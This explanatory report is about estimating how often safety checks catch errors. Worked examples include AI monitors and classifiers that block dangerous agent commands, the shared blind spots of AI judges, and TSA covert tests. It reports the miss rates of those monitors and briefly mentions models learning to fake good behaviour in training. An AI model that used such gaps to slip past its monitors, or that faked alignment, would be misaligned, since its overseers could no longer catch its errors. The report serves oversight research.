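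Records of audits have the same gaps if auditors choose suspicious cases. Choosing cases at random solves that problem, but the result still depends on what the auditors count as an error. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on benefit claims, checks a random sample of its draft decisions for certain types of error that it defines, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The board claimed to be 94% accurate. Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019) reports that a study concluded this figure was inaccurate, and quotes one of the researchers calling it "essentially arbitrary". GAO says the board also tracks what happens when veterans take its decisions to a court. The court applies a standard the board doesn't set, but this record covers only decisions that veterans challenged.

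### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

If two reviewers examine the same cases separately, the overlap between their findings can indicate how many errors both missed. Biologists also use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch are already marked.

The mathematician George Pólya proposed the same approach for proofreaders. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose a text contains *e* errors. One proofreader finds a share *p* of them and the other a share *q*. If they work independently, both find about *pqe* of the same errors. Multiplying their two totals and dividing by the overlap gives

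(*pe* × *qe*)/*pqe* = *e*.

For example, if two proofreaders find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60. Together they found 50 different errors, so about ten remain. Klazar proves that the estimate is usually within a small percentage of the true total when there are many errors and the proofreaders are independent. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects an inspection missed, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes.

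Anthropic's experiment with planted commands allows a test, because the researchers knew the true total. Human testers stopped 143 dangerous commands, the automated classifier blocked 937, and 137 were on both lists. The estimate is

143 × 937/137 ≈ 978.

The true number was 1,053. Together, the testers and the classifier had stopped 943 commands, so the estimate implies that both missed 35, but they actually missed 110. The usual margin of error would not have revealed the problem. The standard formula, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) works through, gives a 95% interval of about 947 to 1,008, which excludes the true number.

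The method underestimated the classifier's miss rate because it effectively tested the classifier only on commands that people had noticed, which tend to be easier for a classifier to recognise too. The classifier blocked 137 of those 143 commands (96%), so an analyst using the overlap would have estimated a miss rate of about 4%. The actual miss rate was 11%, because the classifier blocked only 89% of all the planted commands.

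Two proofreaders who never communicate can still tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a text has 100 obvious errors, of which each proofreader finds 80%, and 100 subtle ones, of which each finds 20%. Each finds 100 errors in total, about 68 of which the other also finds. The estimate based on this overlap is then 147 errors, when the true number is 200.

AI reviewers may also share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the mistakes of several AI graders. On one benchmark of medical conversations, three language models repeated 55.8% of another model's wrong verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. So adding more AI reviewers may produce a lot of agreement without a reliable count of what they all missed.

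The estimates can be accurate when the records fail for different reasons. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions AI agents took, including those missing from every log. It used two sources of evidence, the logs and the final state of the files and data that the agents had changed. In each run, the test system replayed 24 recorded sessions, containing 316 to 353 actions, while interrupting the software that forwarded the logs. It also kept a complete list of the actions and withheld it from the estimator. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to 90%.

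Comparing two sets of logs worked in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions. The same interruptions had removed records from both sets. The final state of the data did not depend on the logs being delivered, so it could reveal actions missing from both sets.

The ratio of the true number of missed items to the estimated number measures how far two sources are from independence. It should be close to 1 when they are independent. In Theodoro's successful test, the median ratio was 1.04. For the testers and the classifier, it was 110/35, or about 3.1. An analyst could multiply the estimate by a safety factor, but even doubling it would have given only 70 missed commands, when the true number was 110.

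A failure may be impossible to detect from the estimate alone. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more records of the actions that the final state of the data couldn't reveal. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. An analyst has to know how each source fails, or make one of them a random sample of cases, so that it isn't systematically more likely to include the errors found by the other.

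Failing to recognise that two reports describe the same error has the opposite effect: it shrinks the overlap, which raises the estimate. Ecologists see this when a mistake in a DNA test makes one animal look like two. In the coding experiment, failing to match ten of the 137 shared commands would have raised the estimate to 1,055. That is almost exactly right, but only because the two mistakes would have cancelled out, so an accurate result in one test is weak evidence that the method will work in the next.

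### Borrowing a rate from a similar system

A new check has no records of its own, so someone writing a safety case may want to use a rate from another system. The two systems should at least have the same trigger, and the people involved should receive similar notice, face similar burdens and have similar amounts at stake. Rates can differ greatly when these conditions differ.

| Condition | Comparison | Rates |
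|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rejected appeals that go to an independent reviewer: automatically in Medicare Advantage, on request on HealthCare.gov | 100% and 4% |
| Notice | People who know they can appeal outside their insurer: Medicare, Medicaid and marketplace plans | 58%, 45% and 34% |
| Cost of using the check | Decisions that people challenge: Facebook and Instagram moderation, HealthCare.gov claims | 6.7% and 0.3% |
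| Stakes | Original Medicare denials that people appeal: ambulance transport, certain medical equipment | 19.6% and 1.5% |

These comparisons show how far off a rate borrowed from another setting could be, but they don't isolate the effect of each condition. Facebook users and patients, for example, differ in much more than the effort it takes them to complain.

Anthropic's account bans allow a rough test of estimating one system's usage rate from another's. Like a social media user, someone who loses an account can complain online with little effort. The three large platforms' complaint systems had usage rates of 6.0% to 9.0%, about twice Anthropic's 3.5%. HealthCare.gov's rate was 0.3%, less than a tenth of Anthropic's. The more similar systems would have given a much closer estimate, but an error of a factor of two is still large in a safety case.

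Rates can differ even when all four conditions look similar. For example, reporting of severe skin reactions to drugs ranged from 4% in a Canadian study to 71.6% at one Australian centre. Klerman and Lee report that the legal settlement rate is often 20% or lower outside the United States, compared with about two-thirds within it. In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, Chang and Hubbard tested the model's predictions on foreign court data instead of assuming that the American results would carry over.

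A single product's measured error rate can change from one test to another. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier with artificial examples, and the classifier missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. It missed 11% of the commands planted for the testers and 17% of the real overreaching actions in Anthropic's earlier evaluation. These tests used different examples and probably different versions of the classifier. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

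When no close match exists, a range is more defensible than a single borrowed figure. Manski and Molinari had an estimate from influenza testing that 85% of negative results were correct. They calculated their covid-19 results for values from 60% to 90% rather than assume that covid-19 tests were equally reliable. A safety case can treat a borrowed trigger rate in the same way. If the system would be acceptably safe at a trigger rate of 20% but not at 5%, and similar checks have had rates both above 20% and below 5%, the developer needs to measure the rate in the new system before relying on the check.

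## Testing a check that is seldom used

Measuring a new check's trigger rate from real errors can take too long. A safeguard against an accident that happens once in a century may never act while the system is in service. The organisation can instead search past decisions for unreported errors, or introduce errors deliberately and see whether the check catches them.

### Re-review, planted errors and drills

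Re-reviewing a random sample of cases, as the health department's inspector general did with insurance denials, measures how common real errors are and what share of them the check corrected. It can also reveal unforeseen kinds of error, but it works only if errors are common enough to appear in the sample. The inspector general found 30 wrongful denials in 247 files. If one denial in 10,000 had been wrongful, finding 30 would have taken about 300,000 files.

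A tester who plants errors knows how many there are, and can calculate what share triggered the check and what share the check corrected, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in coding sessions. This method doesn't measure how common real errors are, and it measures the check's coverage only if the tester also plants errors where the check may not be running.

An unannounced drill runs a staged event from start to finish, so it can also measure whether people act in time. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 drills in 49 New York City emergency departments. Actors arrived with symptoms and a travel history that suggested measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease. Staff masked and isolated the actor in 78% of the drills, and the median time from entry to masking was 1.5 minutes.

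The definition of success matters as much as the number of drills. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports that staff at community health centres in the same city successfully screened the actor in 49 of 50 drills. But a drill counted as a success if staff either gave the actor a mask or referred them to the medical team over a possible infection. An emergency department that handed out a mask and left the actor in the waiting room would have met this definition but failed the stricter test. Health officials still use such drills, and *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 more from the first half of 2026.

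### How many tests are enough

If a check catches none of the errors planted to test it, the result still puts an upper limit on its catch rate for similar errors. A check that catches each error independently with probability *p* misses all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a check catches none of 60 planted errors, its catch rate is therefore below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

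The rule also works in reverse. If a check catches all 60, its miss rate is below about 5% with the same confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 catches in a row.

| Planted errors | If the check catches none | If it catches half (95% interval) | If it catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Below 14% | 30% to 70% | Above 86% |
| 60 | Below 5% | 38% to 62% | Above 95% |
| 300 | Below 1% | 44% to 56% | Above 99% |

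The number of tests a developer needs depends on which trigger rates they must tell apart. Suppose a system is acceptably safe if the trigger rate is 20% but not if it is 5%. Sixty planted errors would set off the check about 12 times at the 20% rate and about three times at the 5% rate. A developer who requires at least seven triggers would have about a 3% chance of rejecting a check whose true rate is 20%, and about the same chance of accepting one whose true rate is 5%. Telling 20% from 15% with the same confidence would take about 800 planted errors.

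These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Showing three reviewers sixty errors gives good evidence about those three people but much weaker evidence about a team of 50. Assuming independence, the 95% interval for the emergency department drills is 69% to 85%, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because many departments took part more than once.

How precisely a random re-review can measure the trigger rate depends on the number of errors in the sample. If a re-review of 3,000 decisions finds no errors, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000, but this result doesn't show whether the check would catch an error.

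### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, has long used planted threats to test its checkpoints. Undercover testers try to carry guns or simulated bombs through. During routine screening, software also adds images of fake threats to X-rays of real bags, according to FEDweek.

The government classifies the detection rates, so much of what the public knows about them comes from leaks. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), TSA's parent department, ran the best-known tests. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. Three catches in 70 tests give a 95% interval of about 1% to 12% for the detection rate, which is enough to show that detection was poor. Zenko points out in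 *How Not to Red Team* that the testers had no specialised background or training. Skilled attackers might therefore have done even better.

The results of a later round of tests also leaked. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quoted a source who put the failure rate at more than half. Asked whether it was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." Outsiders don't know the number of tests or the methods, so they can't tell whether screening improved after 2015. For earlier tests of access to secure areas, DHS OIG (2012) withheld even the number of tests and the names of the airports.

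Tests overstate performance when staff know about them. On 28 April 2006, a TSA official emailed staff a warning about secret tests that described how the testers operated and what they looked like, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). In DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), one manager explained that the warning seemed to be about unauthorised tests by people outside government.

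Staff can recognise a test even without a leaked email. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests by local airport staff with tests of the same kind by visitors from TSA headquarters. At checkpoints, the local testers recorded higher detection rates than the visitors in all three half-year periods, and the gap always exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable results. At one airport, the local official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told GAO that staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

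If screeners recognise even a minority of tests, the measured detection rate can be much too high. If they recognise 30% of tests and stop all of those, but stop only 20% of the others, the measured rate is 44%, more than double the true rate.

The difficulty of the tests also varied. About 80 local teams built their own test items, partly from materials they bought themselves, and TSA officials said this could make a threat easier or harder to find. The scenarios also left gaps. TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks through the faster PreCheck lanes, but only one of the 30 scenarios its operations office planned for the following year used such a lane.

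TSA's inspection office took more precautions. It told an airport's security director about the tests just before they began, tested several checkpoints at the same time, and left after one round because word spreads quickly. It also chose airports at random and discarded results from screeners who had already seen the same test item.

A well-designed test still achieves little if nobody acts on the result. From 2015 onwards, the inspection office submitted nine vulnerabilities to a TSA process for fixing them, and the process had formally resolved none by September 2018. GAO reported that the department later added deadlines. But CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes another failure to act, this time on a new round of covert tests by DHS OIG. DHS OIG issued its report on 1 November 2025, and nearly five months later TSA had not sent the required response. The department had restricted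 a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership.

### Probability of failure on demand

Engineers in the chemical and oil industries have a similar problem with devices such as emergency shut-off valves, which can stand idle for years. A valve may seize up without anyone noticing until the next test or emergency. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that such a device doesn't work when it is needed.

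Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per year, and engineers test the device every *T* years and immediately repair any failure they find. The device works just after a test. After *t* years, the probability that it has failed is about *λt*, provided that this is small. An emergency is equally likely at any time between tests, so the average probability is half of the value at the end of the interval:

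probability of failure on demand ≈ *λT*/2.

A device that fails once in ten years has a *λ* of 0.1. With yearly tests, its average probability of failure on demand is 0.1 × 1/2, or 5%. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4%.

The formula assumes that every test reveals every hidden failure. If the yearly test misses a fifth of them, and those remain until engineers replace the device after ten years, the average rises to about 14%. The missed failures contribute 10 of those 14 percentage points.

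Human checks fit this formula poorly. A valve usually keeps working until it breaks, and then stays broken until someone repairs it. A reviewer can catch one error and miss another a minute later, so passing a test doesn't reduce the chance of a miss to zero, and testing twice as often doesn't halve it. The chance also depends on the error and the circumstances. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, people stopped a much smaller share of the dangerous commands that appeared late in a session. Tests can also make people more careful for a while or teach them to recognise one.

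Some parts of a human check do resemble the valve. A reporting address can stop working, or a reviewer can lose access to the records, and the fault remains until someone notices it. Regular test messages might have exposed the spam filtering that hid the AI model's false tip from the Philadelphia police. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) similarly recommends drills that measure how long staff take to halt an AI system.

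If the reporting route fails 5% of the times it is needed, and reviewers miss 40% of the errors that reach them, the check misses 43% of errors (1 − 0.95 × 0.60). A perfectly reliable route would only lower this to 40%, so the developer should improve the reviewing first.

### Capacity limits

A drill with a single case can't show whether staff could handle many at once. If a monitor flags *N* cases and a team has time to review only *K* of them, picked at random, the team will on average see *K*/*N* of the errors among them. A team that reviews 500 of 5,000 flagged cases this way will miss about 90% of the flagged errors, however good its judgement is.

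Making a monitor more sensitive can reduce the share of errors that the review team sees. Suppose a monitor flags 500 cases a week, including 60% of the errors, and the team reads them all. A more sensitive setting flags 90% of the errors but produces 5,000 flags a week. The team can still read only 500, so if it picks them at random, it sees 9% of the errors instead of 60%.

Sorting the flags by apparent seriousness helps if the real errors end up near the top. The trigger rate then depends on the ranking as well as the monitor, so the developer needs to test both.

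Average workloads can also be misleading, because errors often arrive together. A faulty software update might produce 3,000 flags in one day for a team that usually gets 70. To test whether staff can handle this, a drill has to include a realistic surge of cases and count only the corrections they make in time.

### Safeguards that miss the same errors

Planted errors can also show whether two safeguards fail independently, as many arguments for defence in depth assume. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several safeguards on 560 written examples of agent actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did.

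Combining different kinds of safeguard worked much better. A set of fixed rules that searched each action for dangerous patterns missed 13.4% on its own. 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate. For two layers that each miss a share *p* and together miss a share *J*, this number is ln *J*/ln *p*. For the two judges, it is ln 0.052/ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Pairs of judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the rules plus one judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

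A safeguard's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other safeguards. Extending the rules to cover cloud systems cut their own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the extended rules caught nothing that three judges and the original rules had missed when combined.

The rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from areas that the original rules did not target. An attacker who knew the patterns could also write commands to avoid them, but the study did not test this. Yang found no sign that the rules and the judges tended to miss the same actions, but had too little data to establish that their misses were independent.

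The study also shows how a developer can mistake triggering a check for correcting an error. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human instead of deciding. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on which count was used. The lower rate is right only if a person reviews every referral and blocks the action.

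Safeguards can fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem explains this with a model from research on software reliability. Let *b* be the probability that a builder makes an error on a given task, and *t* the probability that a tester would miss it. Both vary between tasks. The share of tasks with an undetected error is

E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E means the average over tasks and the covariance, Cov, is positive if the tasks on which the builder makes more errors are also those on which the tester misses more.

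Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. On the easy tasks, the builder makes an error 2% of the time and the tester misses 10% of errors. On the hard tasks, the figures are 18% and 70%. The averages are 10% and 40%, and multiplying them gives an estimate of 4% for the share of tasks with an undetected error. The true share is (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.70)/2, or 6.4%.

The same example shows how planted errors can be too easy. If someone planted errors evenly across the tasks, the tester would miss 40% of them. But the tester misses 64% of the builder's errors, because they are mostly in the hard tasks. Ghanem proposes dividing the second rate by the first, which gives 1.6 here and would give 1 if the builder and tester were independent. To calculate this ratio, a developer needs planted errors and some real ones, for example from a random re-review or past incidents.

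Ghanem summarises an experiment that found evidence of this problem in programs written by AI. Coding agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and many of the programs failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, a vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

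Dung and Mai look for shared weaknesses by argument rather than experiment. They compare seven methods of making AI systems safe with seven conditions in which the methods might fail. They judge that training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model could all fail under the same five conditions. One is that a model learns to fake good behaviour early in training. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it gives no probabilities, but it could help a developer decide which joint failures to test.

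### A combined estimate for an invented deployment

A hypothetical company lets an AI agent edit customer records in 20,000 sessions a week. An automatic monitor flags suspicious sessions, and a small team reviews the flags and reverses harmful changes. Nobody has found a serious error in the first six months. The company treats the team's review as the later check, so an error triggers the check only if the monitor flags the session and someone on the team opens it.

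The company starts with a range for each rate:

- **Coverage: 80% to 95%.** The monitor reads 95% of sessions, but errors may be more common in the others.
- **Trigger rate: 10% to 60%.** Results from similar systems suggest that the monitor would flag 15% to 90% of covered errors. The team has time to open 400 of the 600 flags it receives each week and picks them at random, so about two-thirds of the flagged errors would reach a reviewer.
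- **Correction rate: 50% to 80%.** This comes from a few drills.

Multiplying the three lowest rates gives a catch rate of 4% (0.80 × 0.10 × 0.50), and multiplying the three highest gives about 46% (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80). These are extremes, because all three rates would have to be at their lowest or highest together.

The company can decide what to measure first by working out how much knowing each rate exactly would narrow the range.

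| Rate the company measures | Assumed result | Range for the catch rate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4% to 46% | 11 |
| Coverage | 90% | 4.5% to 43% | 10 |
| Correction rate | 65% | 5% to 37% | 7 |
| Trigger rate | 30% | 12% to 23% | 2 |

Measuring the trigger rate would narrow the estimate most, because the highest value for the trigger rate is six times the lowest. The highest value is only 1.6 times the lowest for the correction rate and 1.2 times the lowest for coverage.

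No real measurement would be exact. Suppose the company plants 100 errors in sessions that the monitor reads, spread over ten weeks so that they don't give away the test or crowd out real flags. If 30 of them reach a reviewer, the 95% interval for the trigger rate is 22% to 40%, and the range for the catch rate narrows to between 9% and 30%. If the company planted 400 errors and the same share reached a reviewer, the interval would be 26% to 35%. The correction rate would then be the largest source of uncertainty, and running more drills would help more than planting more errors.

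The company should run those drills on errors that the monitor has flagged. Errors that the monitor misses never reach the team, and they may be harder for people to recognise too, so including them could make the correction rate look too low.

The planted errors may still be easier to detect than real ones. If real errors reach a reviewer only half as often as planted ones, the bottom of the range falls from 9% back to about 4%. A random re-review of sessions would use real errors, but it may not find any. If experts examined 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and found no serious errors, the rate of serious errors in such sessions would probably be below one in 1,000. With 19,400 unflagged sessions a week, up to 19 serious errors could be missed weekly.
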